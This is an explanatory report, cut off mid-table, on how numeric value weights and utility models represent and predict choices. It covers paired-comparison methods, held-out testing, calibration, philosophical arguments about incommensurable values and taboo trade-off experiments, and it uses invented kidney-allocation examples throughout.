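# Numeric value profiles: what is gained and lost by weighting values, and how well the weights predict unseen choices

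## What a numeric value profile is and how its predictions are tested

A numeric value profile is a set of numbers, usually one per value, meant to summarise what a person or an AI system cares about. For someone deciding which patient gets a donated kidney, the profile might include one number for the years of life a transplant adds and another for the dependents a patient supports. Each number is a weight that measures how much a one-unit change in the attribute counts towards choosing an option. Psychologists, economists, decision analysts and, more recently, AI researchers estimate these weights from questionnaires or past choices and use them to predict choices they have not observed.

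Experiments of this kind go back about a century. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide. The students had to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even when the two seemed equal, which researchers call a forced choice. Thurstone then converted their answers into positions on a single scale of seriousness.

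### Why write values as numbers

A numeric value profile is appealing largely because it needs only a fraction of the possible comparisons. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so asking about all of them quickly becomes impractical. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, studies AI language models using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a ten per cent fall in global poverty. These make 124,750 pairs. By default, the method asks a model about only some 9,000 of them and uses the fitted numbers to predict its choices on the rest.

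Numbers also make it possible to compare choosers. Two people may agree that life-years and dependents both matter but differ in how they trade them off, with one giving up four years of a patient's life for each dependent and the other giving up ten. These comparisons need care because choosers can start from different beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of an AI model that believes cancer has already been cured. It may assign little utility to the outcome "cancer has been cured" because, given that belief, nothing would change.

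A third use of numeric weights is to inspect and correct values. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a guide for civil servants, recommends explicit weights for some early-stage policy choices because they make trade-offs transparent and let analysts test whether changing a weight changes the ranking of options. Training may have given AI systems values that nobody chose, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that developers may need to inspect and revise those values as carefully as they manage the systems' capabilities.

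Some things people care about can't be given a finite weight. One example is consent, for a doctor who would never take a kidney from an unwilling donor, whatever the benefit. Mazeika and colleagues concede that only infinite values could express such a rule.

### From weights to a predicted choice

The usual way to combine weights is the additive model, which scores an option by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding the results. For an option $x$ with attributes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is

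$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

Adding the values this way assumes that they can be measured on one scale and that a year of life counts the same no matter how many dependents a patient has.

A kidney allocator might give a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.4 to each dependent. These numbers, like all the kidney figures below, are invented. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, so A scores 0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependents, so B scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.2 less than A.

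People do not always choose the option with the higher score, least of all when the scores are close. The logistic choice rule therefore turns the lead into a probability:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A) - s(B))}}.$$

A lead of zero gives an option a 50% chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. A's lead of 0.2 gives 55%, so the profile predicts that the allocator is slightly more likely to pick A than B, and that B would get the kidney about 45 times if the same question came up a hundred times.

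The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off, which is that one dependent counts as much as four years. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the allocator acts on that trade-off. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the trade-off unchanged but raises A's lead to 2 and the predicted chance of choosing A to 88%.

A weight depends on the unit or range it applies to, so it does not by itself measure how important a value is. If the allocator's file recorded decades instead of years, the first weight would become 1.0 and exceed the 0.4 for dependents, with no change in anyone's values. The UK government guide warns against weighting by importance alone, using the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight in that decision. The guide's weights depend on the gap between the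 best and worst options on each criterion, and on how much that gap matters. Its weights are per range and the allocator's are per unit, so weights from one system have to be converted before they can be used in the other.

Researchers estimate weights from choices by finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) does this for AI language models. In one version of the task, a model chooses between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The researchers code the levels as −1, 0 and 1, subtract one drug's levels from the other's, and fit the logistic rule with one weight for each of the four differences. They also fit a constant, which accounts for any tendency to pick the option labelled A.

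### Rankings and outcome utilities

A ranking contains less information than a set of weights. "A above B" gives the order but not the distance, so it cannot distinguish a near tie from a certain choice. A ranking of values, such as "life-years first, dependents second", does not predict the choice in most hard cases because it does not specify how many dependents would outweigh ten life-years.

An outcome utility is a single number given to a whole outcome, and it doesn't show which values produced it. Outcome utilities do preserve the distance between outcomes. If a researcher has only the utilities for the two patients, 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, the logistic rule gives the same 55% as before. But those utilities don't help to score a new patient, C, who would gain 5 years and has four dependents, because they contain no information about what years or dependents are worth.

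The gap is clear when two allocators make the same choice between A and B. The second allocator below gives a small weight to years (0.02) and no weight to dependents.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Score, first allocator (0.1 and 0.4) | Score, second allocator (0.02 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

A leads B by 0.2 for both allocators, so each has a predicted 55% chance of choosing A over B. The first has a predicted 52% chance of choosing C over A, while the second has only about a 43% chance. Questions about A and B alone could not have distinguished the two allocators, no matter how many were asked.

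### Turning pairwise choices into scores

Outcome utilities usually come from many pairwise choices. Each choice shows only which option was picked, but the amount of disagreement across choices indicates how far apart the options are. In Thurstone's hypothetical example, if 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B must be further apart in seriousness than B and C. If every judge agreed about every pair, the data would give only the order of the crimes.

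Two formulas do most of this work. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each option $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic rule again, but the scores are obtained differently. In the basic Bradley–Terry model, each option has its own separate score, as a football team might have a rating. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that this leaves no clear way to score a new option. Statisticians had solved this problem by 1973 by building each score from weighted features of the option, such as a team's line-up or funding. The model then becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, and it can score a team that has never played.

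The Thurstonian model assumes that the perceived value of an option varies from one occasion to the next along a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Option $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 2.0 and 1.8 and a spread of 1 for both patients, the chance of choosing A is 56%, close to the logistic answer. The spreads can differ, though. If B's file is vague and B's spread is 3, the same gap of 0.2 yields only about 52.5%. Mazeika and colleagues use this version and estimate a separate average and spread for every outcome. The basic Bradley–Terry model has no such allowance for options that are harder to judge than others. Otherwise the choice between the two formulas matters little, since the logistic and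 normal curves have nearly the same shape once their scales match.

The probability can describe variation within one person or across a group. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also from 1927, begins with one judge who answers the same question differently on different occasions, so 55% describes that judge's wavering. The seriousness scale, however, came from 266 students who each judged a pair once. A figure of 55% there describes a divided group whose members might all be perfectly firm, so a profile fitted to a group's choices may describe none of its members. Thurstone called the step from one judge to a group a weak point in the argument, and wrote in the companion paper that it was safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way". Sun and colleagues make the same group assumption when they derive the Bradley–Terry model for AI training data. They treat each annotator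 as fully consistent and attribute the randomness to which annotator happens to answer.

### Held-out tests, chance and ceiling

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any set of past choices, including their accidental features. To see whether it also predicts new choices, researchers use a held-out test, which checks a fitted model on choices that they did not use to fit it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the analyst splits the data into a training set and a test set, fits the model on the first and measures its errors on the second. When data are scarce, the analyst can cut them into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, repeat until every part has served once as the test, and average the errors. Liang notes that a model with only a few parameters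 can do without this safeguard. Two weights fitted to hundreds of kidney choices are much less likely to fit accidental features of the data than five hundred outcome utilities, each with its own spread.

All versions of a decision problem must go in the same set, either fitting or testing. Freedman and Toni show each problem to a model in four versions, with the attributes in different orders and the labels A and B swapped. They use 400 problems for fitting and 100 others for testing, and keep all four versions of a problem together. If they had shuffled the versions freely, many test questions would have been versions of problems used for fitting.

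A profile's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a floor and a ceiling. In a forced choice between two options, guessing is right 50% of the time, but the accuracy of a simple rule is often a fairer floor. If an allocator picks the patient with more years to gain in 80% of cases, a rule that always predicts this choice is 80% accurate, so a profile that is also 80% accurate predicts no better than the rule.

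The ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, given how often the chooser contradicts their own earlier choices. If the invented 55% for A over B is exactly right, the best strategy is to predict A every time, which will be correct 55% of the time. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point by noting that 55% accuracy would be very good for predicting from past returns whether a share price will rise, but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

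They propose to report how much of the distance between floor and ceiling a model covers:

$$\frac{\text{error of the crude rule} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of the crude rule} - \text{lowest achievable error}}.$$

With invented figures, if guessing is wrong 50% of the time, the model 26% and the best possible predictor 20%, the model has achieved 24 of the 30 available points, or 80%. (Fudenberg and colleagues call this ratio completeness. It has no connection with completeness in the theory of preference, the condition that, of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.)

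Estimating the ceiling on accuracy requires repeated answers to the same questions. With enough of them, a lookup table that predicts the most common answer to each question comes close to the lowest achievable error. If each question appears only once and the table is scored on the answers it has stored, it will make no errors and the ceiling will seem to be 100%. This is why, as *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes, the method of Fudenberg and colleagues requires held-out data to estimate both the lowest achievable error and the model's error.

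The lookup table can also set the ceiling too low. If an allocator always considers a patient's age, but the data record only years gained and dependents, cases that look identical in the data will receive different decisions, and a consistent allocator will seem inconsistent. The analyst could avoid this error by asking the allocator the same full question twice. When a model is near a ceiling that depends on the recorded attributes, as Liang says, better formulas for the same attributes will not help, and the analyst has to measure something new.

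### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy measures only how often the predicted option was chosen, so a model that gives A a 55% chance has the same accuracy as one that gives A a 95% chance. A model's probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often its predictions are right. For example, about 55% of the choices to which it assigns 55% should go the predicted way. If the allocator picks A in 55 of 100 repetitions, both models are right 55 times, but only the first is calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. When the labels A and B are assigned at random, a model that always assigns 50% to each option is calibrated, but it doesn't help predict which one will be chosen.

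The way researchers record the answers can hide the difference. Mazeika and colleagues ask an AI model each question twenty times, ten in each order, and record the share of answers for each outcome. To calculate accuracy, they reduce each share to a yes or no, so 11 answers out of 20 count the same as 20 out of 20. This tests whether the fitted utilities predict the majority answer, but not whether the predicted probabilities are right. It also raises the accuracy ceiling close to 100%, because a majority answer varies much less than a single one. Freedman and Toni compare predictions with individual answers, so inconsistent answers from a model lower the ceiling. Accuracy figures from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

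Thurstone came closer to a calibration check in 1927. He used the scale to calculate what share of students should call one offence worse than another, then compared that with the share who did. But he had built the scale from the same students' answers, so the comparison tested how well the scale fit those answers rather than how well it predicted held-out ones.

### Three kinds of unseen choice

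"Unseen" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

A **new pairing** combines two known options that the chooser has not yet chosen between. For example, the allocator has chosen between A and B and between B and C, and now has to choose between A and C. Outcome utilities are enough to predict this choice, provided the choices follow a reasonably steady order. The held-out pairs of Mazeika and colleagues are of this kind, because the fitted model already has a utility for both outcomes but was not fitted to that comparison.

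A **new option** is one that appeared in no earlier question but can be described by known attributes, such as a patient D who would gain 12 years and has three dependents. The first allocator's weights give D a score of 2.4, while outcome utilities give D no score. The prediction depends on the weights holding for combinations of attributes outside the data, so a test of it has to keep whole options out of the training set, not just pairs. In Freedman and Toni's design, three levels on four attributes allow only 81 different profiles, while the 400 training problems contain 800 profile slots. Nearly every profile in the test problems has therefore probably appeared in training, paired with a different profile. Their test therefore mainly covers new pairings, although their fitted weights could also score a profile absent from training.

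A **new setting** is a different kind of task or behaviour. For example, weights fitted to an allocator's answers on a questionnaire might be used to predict how the same person divides a hospital's budget between wards. The attributes may need translating, the stakes are real, and habits or rules that played no part in the questionnaire may determine the choices. An ordinary held-out test does not measure how well the weights predict in a new setting, because its training and test questions come from the same source. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines transfer error as the error of a model fitted in one domain when it predicts data from another. Measuring it requires data from several domains, because weights from one questionnaire could predict one hospital's budget well or badly by luck.

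## Whether different values can share one scale

The predictions described so far all compare two numbers, such as the kidney allocator's scores for patients A and B. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. People's values may not fit on a single scale like this, because a person may refuse to trade one value for any amount of another, or may be unable to rank two options at all. These two problems need different remedies.

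### What a single scale requires

A utility function gives every option a number, so that one option has a higher number than another exactly when the chooser prefers it, and two options have the same number exactly when the chooser is indifferent between them. It can exist only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser considers at least one of them as good as the other. They are transitive if a chooser who considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also considers A at least as good as C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

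If the options can be put in a list, even an endless one, complete and transitive preferences among them can be represented by numbers. Dean proves this in *Utility Maximization 2* by taking the options in order and giving each one a number that ranks it correctly against the earlier ones. This is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers. The 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study would therefore have exact utilities if an AI model's preferences among them were complete and transitive.

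Years of life, measured on a continuous scale, have more possible values than any list can hold. The economist Gerard Debreu added a continuity condition for such quantities in the 1950s. Roughly, if one patient remains at least as good a choice as another through a series of ever smaller changes, that must still be true at the point the changes approach. Complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of quantities always have a utility function. That function need not be a weighted sum, which also requires each value to keep the same weight across situations.

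### Strict priority

Suppose an allocator always picks the patient with more years to gain, however small the difference, and considers dependents only to break an exact tie. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. These preferences are complete and transitive but not continuous. The allocator picks a patient with no dependents who would gain ten years and a month over a patient with two dependents who would gain ten years, and would do the same if the extra month were a day or a second. But if both would gain exactly ten years, the allocator picks the patient with two dependents.

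Debreu showed that these preferences have no utility function at all. Dean's version of the proof starts by supposing that there is one, $u$, and considers two patients for every possible number of years $a$, one with one dependent and one with two. The patient with two dependents wins the tie, and anyone with more years beats both. So for every $a$, and every $b$ larger than $a$,

$$u(a,2) > u(a,1) \quad\text{and}\quad u(b,1) > u(a,2).$$

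The first inequality leaves a gap on the number line between $u(a,1)$ and $u(a,2)$. The second puts the whole gap for $b$ above the gap for $a$, so no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each possible number of years has its own fraction. But the fractions can be put in a list and the possible numbers of years cannot, so there are too few fractions and $u$ cannot exist.

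The proof works only if the top-priority attribute varies continuously. For a doctor who will never take a kidney without consent, the top attribute is yes-or-no, and a utility function does exist. It could give one point for consent and $y/(1+y)$ points for $y$ years gained. The points for years never reach one, so no number of years makes up for missing consent. But the first year is worth 0.5 points and the twentieth about 0.002, so there is no fixed weight per year. With a fixed weight, enough years would outweigh consent. A rule that a self-driving car must spare people before any number of animals has the same form.

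Strict priority can still be written in numbers if each option gets a list of numbers instead of a single score. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that such lists, compared in dictionary order, can represent any transitive ordering of alternatives. The allocator's list is years followed by dependents. It gives the right choice every time, but it contains no exchange rate between the two.

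A very large weight may be good enough in practice. Suppose the files record whole years, no patient has more than five dependents, and the analyst sets the weights at 10 per year and 1 per dependent. One extra year then outweighs any possible difference in dependents, so the model always matches the allocator's choice, including in a held-out test on files from the same range. But suppose a woman who runs a children's home has twelve dependents, and a man with none would gain one year more than she would. The model picks her by 12 points to 10, while the allocator picks him. The model also fails if the hospital starts recording months, because an extra month is worth only 0.83 points, less than a single dependent. With a weight of 1,000 per year, both failures could still occur, but only with more dependents or smaller differences in time.

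The philosopher James Griffin called strict priority "trumping", meaning that any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. He distinguished it from "discontinuity", where only a large enough amount of the first value outranks any amount of the second. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates both with the use of one's limbs and eating chocolate. If the first trumps the second, no amount of chocolate is worth losing the use of a little finger. If the two are discontinuous, a very large amount of chocolate might be worth that loss, but no amount would be worth a loss above some threshold, perhaps the use of a big toe.

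Griffin counted both as kinds of incommensurability, although in either case the chooser can rank every pair of options. Discontinuity even fits on an ordinary scale if additional units of one value count for less and less. If a patient's first dependent adds 0.4 points, the second 0.2, the third 0.1 and so on, the total never reaches 0.8, so eight extra years at 0.1 each outrank any number of dependents. In this report, two options are instead incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, so the ranking is incomplete.

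### The small improvement argument

The best-known case for incommensurability comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, is equally suited to both, and has an equal chance of success in each. Neither career seems better. If that meant they were equally good, a slight improvement to one should make it the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. In Chang's version, the improvement is ten dollars on the clarinettist's salary. The argument has three premises:

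1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
2. The musical career with the extra ten dollars is better than the musical career without it.
3. The musical career with the extra ten dollars is not better than the legal career.

Suppose the two original careers were equally good. Anything better than one would then be better than the other, so by premise 2 the improved musical career would be better than the legal one, which contradicts premise 3. The careers are therefore not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better, so they are incommensurable.

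Premise 2 is hard to dispute, since only the money differs. Premises 1 and 3 rest on the careers differing in many ways, with no obvious rate for trading one difference against another. Premise 1 requires the same utility for both careers, and premise 2 requires a higher one for the improved career, so no assignment of numbers can also satisfy premise 3. Andersson and Herlitz conclude more generally in *Value Incommensurability* that if incommensurability is possible, real numbers cannot accurately represent values.

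The same argument works for preferences if "preferred to" replaces "better than". That version is more directly relevant to a profile of what someone cares about, and it is also older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

Even if the argument succeeds, many choices between very different goods remain easy. *Problems of Incommensurability* compares two societies, one with much more liberty and the other with only trivially more equality. The first is better, other things being equal, even if liberty and equality have no common unit. For Boot, comparison fails only when neither value is clearly more important and both differences are significant. His example is a budget that can treat 500 of 1,000 patients. Half are seriously ill and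 would each gain one year of healthy life, while the other half are less ill and would each gain two. Boot argues that such cases have no determinate weight for need against benefit. An analyst could still fit a weight, but it would be more precise than the values it represents.

### Ignorance, vagueness and other replies

Perhaps one career is better and the chooser does not know which. Someone who thinks law might turn out much better than music, or much worse, won't expect an extra ten dollars to settle the choice. Premise 3 would then seem true even if it were false. Andersson and Herlitz reply that some comparisons stay hard however much one studies them, such as whether music is a higher art than sculpture. That reply is fair for the arts, but ignorance explains more of the difficulty in comparing careers, because so much depends on how life in each one would turn out.

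John Broome and several other philosophers attribute the difficulty to vagueness instead. The word "bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs cannot settle, and "better career" may have them too. On this view, one of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) does hold between law and music, but it is indeterminate which.

Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Suppose the legal career improves in tiny steps from dismal to splendid while the musical career stays the same. Music is better than the worst legal career and worse than the best. If incommensurability exists, there is a stretch of steps where neither career is better, and the upper edge of that stretch should be vague. At that edge, music is definitely not better than law, but it is unclear whether law is better than music. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if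 it is false that music is better, and not false that law is better, then law is better. So there can be no unclear cases at the edge, and the stretch would need perfectly sharp boundaries, which is hard to believe.

*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier. The same reasoning shows that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. It follows that some but not all of the crown is part of the statue, which is plainly wrong.

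The counterexample undermines Broome's proof but doesn't show that the diagnosis of vagueness is wrong. Its defenders point out that everyone already accepts that vagueness exists, so using it here requires no new assumption. Chang objects that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding how to use the word, but a real question about which of two careers to prefer would remain after such a decision. Dorr and colleagues answer that the same puzzlement arises over which careers count as "good", a word that is certainly vague.

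Derek Parfit accepts that neither career is better and that they are not exactly equal, and proposes that they are roughly equal. In his example, a poet and a novelist compete for a literary prize and neither deserves it more. A second poet could be slightly better than the first without being better than the novelist. Parfit calls this imprecision "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", rather than a result of vague words or missing information. His term suggests a narrow range of near ties, but *Judging Without Scales* (Grant, 2014) argues that the range can be wide, since even a large improvement may not make one option the uniquely correct choice.

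Chang proposes a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their achievements are too different for them to be equally creative. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart because he is clearly worse. If one small step in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, every sculptor in the line is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. But arguments of this form also "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

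Parity is also hard to define. Chang compares it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which has a size but favours neither city. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that one city can't have more distance than the other in the way that one career might have more value than another. He defines parity using only "better than". Two items are on a par if neither is better and a third item connects them, for example by being better than one and only just failing to be better than the other. This makes parity precise but doesn't restore the single scale, because a number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

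Dorr and colleagues defend the opposite view, that any two things with some degree of goodness are comparable in goodness. They argue largely from ordinary reasoning. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, people conclude that Kyle's is better, which would be a mistake if the papers could be incommensurable. Likewise, if one career is good and another isn't, the first seems obviously better. But if incommensurability were common, some good careers would be incommensurable with careers that aren't good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to arguments based on the principle that something good is better than something that isn't, and defends the possibility of incomparable values.

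Dorr and colleagues suspect that the premises of the small improvement argument seem true only because standards shift. When a hiring committee calls two CVs equally good, it would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would have made one of them better. The committee was using a coarse standard, and the objection relies on a finer one. In a companion paper, they conclude that everyone has complete preferences. Even so, they explain many hard cases by vagueness, so a complete ranking may exist without any definite fact about how many years of life one dependent is worth. Someone estimating weights then faces much the same difficulty as if the values were incommensurable.

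### What forced choices hide

Thurstone's students and most AI models in these experiments face forced choices, which always produce an answer, so the data look complete even if the preferences are not. If someone picks law half the time and music half the time, a fitted model gives the two careers the same utility, whether the person is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable and picks arbitrarily.

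Slightly improving one option helps to tell these apart. Suppose the person also picks a better-paid musical career over the original one 95% of the time. Under the logistic rule, the even split means that law and the original musical career score the same, and the 95% means that the improved one scores about three points higher. The person should then pick the improved career over law about 95% of the time, which is roughly what someone indifferent between the original two would do. If they still pick it over law only about half the time, the careers do not fit on that scale, and incommensurability is a possible explanation.

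Another possible explanation is that the person's opinion of the legal career varies a great deal from day to day, which the Thurstonian model would express as a large spread. A small improvement to the musical career would then make little difference to the choice. But a large spread would also pull all comparisons with the legal career towards 50%, so asking the person to choose between it and a few plainly worse jobs would test this explanation.

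Arbitrary picking also produces apparent cycles. Someone might always take the extra ten dollars but choose at random between law and either version of the musical career. They will pick law over the improved musical career half the time, and the original musical career over law half the time. Both happen in a quarter of cases, and the three choices then form a cycle. An indifferent person would answer this way only by mistake. Low rates of cycles, such as Mazeika and colleagues found in larger AI models, are therefore some evidence against widespread incommensurability, but this evidence is much weaker when few of the options are slight improvements on others.

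Consistent answers can also mislead. Chang holds that when two options are on a par, people can create a reason to stick with one by committing to it. A person who has committed to a career in law will choose it every time, and the fitted model will show a large lead for law that did not exist before the commitment.

### Predicting with a set of utilities

If one utility function is too precise, a set of them may do better. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Each permissible pattern of preference could then have its own utility function. With $U$ as the whole set, an option $x$ is at least as good as $y$ only if every function in the set agrees:

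$$x \succsim y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Where the functions disagree, the model makes no prediction.

Robert Aumann began the formal study of utility without completeness, where a chooser may be unable to rank some options, in 1962. He showed that, under certain conditions, a single function can still give a higher number to whichever option the chooser prefers. But a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference, because the chooser may be unable to rank the two options. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of functions can solve this problem for lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. Their theorem assumes versions of transitivity and continuity, along with independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change their order. Under these conditions,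 there is a set of utility functions such that the chooser considers one lottery at least as good as another if and only if every function gives it at least as high an expected utility. The theorem allows incomplete preferences, but continuity rules out giving one value strict priority over another.

Suppose the allocator is sure that a year is worth 0.1 points but thinks either 0.4 or 1.0 is a reasonable weight for a dependent. One dependent is then worth either four years or ten.

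| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Score with weights 0.1 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.1 and 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Both sets of weights put C and D above A and B, which settles four of the six possible pairs. They give opposite rankings of A and B, and of C and D, so the model makes no prediction for those two pairs. If A's gain rises from 20 years to 21, A scores better on both sets, but the two sets still rank A and B in opposite orders. This is the pattern in Raz's example. B ranks higher on both sets if A would gain fewer than 18 years, A ranks higher on both if it would gain more than 30, and in between there is no ranking. So even a large improvement in A may not settle the ranking, as Grant argues.

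If the allocator has to choose between A and B anyway and picks each half the time, the value of a dependent in a single-scale model will be exactly five years. That figure fits the even split, but it also implies that a small improvement to A would lead the allocator to pick A more than half the time.

A set of utility functions can yield a prediction even where the outcomes have no ranking. The philosopher Caspar Hare considers a case that can be put as a coin toss. One ticket gives the better-paid musical career on heads and the better-paid legal career on tails. The second ticket gives the ordinary legal career on heads and the ordinary musical career on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, neither ticket gives a better outcome. But every utility function in the set gives the first ticket a higher expected utility, because it offers an even chance of the same two careers with more pay.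 Hare agrees that one should take the first ticket.

A set of weightings predicts fewer choices than a single weighting. If the set includes every positive pair of weights, it ranks one patient above another only when that patient is ahead on both attributes, which in the table covers just D against B. A fair test should therefore report how many pairs the model ranks as well as how often it ranks them correctly. Researchers also need the right data to estimate the set, such as questions with a "cannot decide" answer or a series of gradual improvements.

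### Taboo trade-offs

Some people object to putting certain values on one scale at all. Raz gives the example of being offered money to leave one's spouse for a month, which people usually meet with indignation. He thinks that refusing to treat companionship and money as comparable is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He doesn't think the indignation shows that companionship trumps money, meaning that it is worth more than any sum.

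Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react to such comparisons. For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from political groups at a university and identified 90 as consistent libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. These students judged five routine purchases, such as food or a house, and nine "taboo" ones, such as votes, body parts for transplant or the right to adopt an orphan. On a 1-to-7 index of moral outrage, which combined ratings of anger, harsh judgement and willingness to punish, taboo trades averaged 4.48 and routine ones 2.68. The libertarians, of whom there were only 12, showed hardly any outrage at the taboo trades.

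The students also rated how willing they were to volunteer against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before judging the trades and half afterwards. Liberals who answered before averaged 4.35 and those who answered afterwards averaged 5.68. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. They theorise that merely thinking about a taboo trade makes people want to reaffirm their values.

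In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on saving Johnny or on other hospital needs. In the "tragic" version, Robert had only one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny.

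| Average outrage at Robert (1 to 7) | Money against a life | One life against another |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny saved | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Johnny not saved | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| Quick, easy decision | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Long, difficult decision | 4.48 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert for taking his time when a life was at stake on both sides, but worse of him when the alternative was money. He was rated most favourably (1.51) when he quickly chose Johnny over the money, and least favourably (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. Using a numeric profile assumes that a good chooser weighs values carefully, yet people condemned careful weighing when it set a life against money. Those who read the money version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign (4.88 against 4.06), though Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the story may simply have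 made the need for medical resources seem greater.

These experiments recorded ratings and intentions, and nobody had to give up money or a life. Tetlock and colleagues warn that people's actual choices may contradict their claim that a value is infinitely important. Tetlock's review *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Robert's decision to spend $1,000,000 on "other hospital needs" might meet less outrage if those needs were described as other children's lives. A questionnaire about the price of a life may therefore record a refusal to answer such questions, while the same person's choices between hospital budgets imply a finite weight.

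## Whether a value keeps the same weight in every situation

Even when a chooser can rank all the options on one scale, so that incommensurability is not a problem, the additive model also requires each value to keep the same weight in every situation. The kidney allocator's profile gives 0.4 points to each dependent, whether the patient would gain two years or thirty, and no matter who else lives in the patient's home. Someone could have a complete and stable ranking of patients without valuing dependents this way, and then no fixed weight would match all of their choices.

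### When scores can be added

Adding scores relies on preferential independence, the condition that trade-offs among some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. The invented allocator below violates this condition. Patient E would gain 15 years and has one dependent, while patient F would gain 10 years and has three.

| Is there another adult at home? | Patient E | Patient F | Choice |
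|---|---|---|---|
| No, for both patients | 15 years, 1 dependent | 10 years, 3 dependents | F |
| Yes, for both patients | 15 years, 1 dependent | 10 years, 3 dependents | E |

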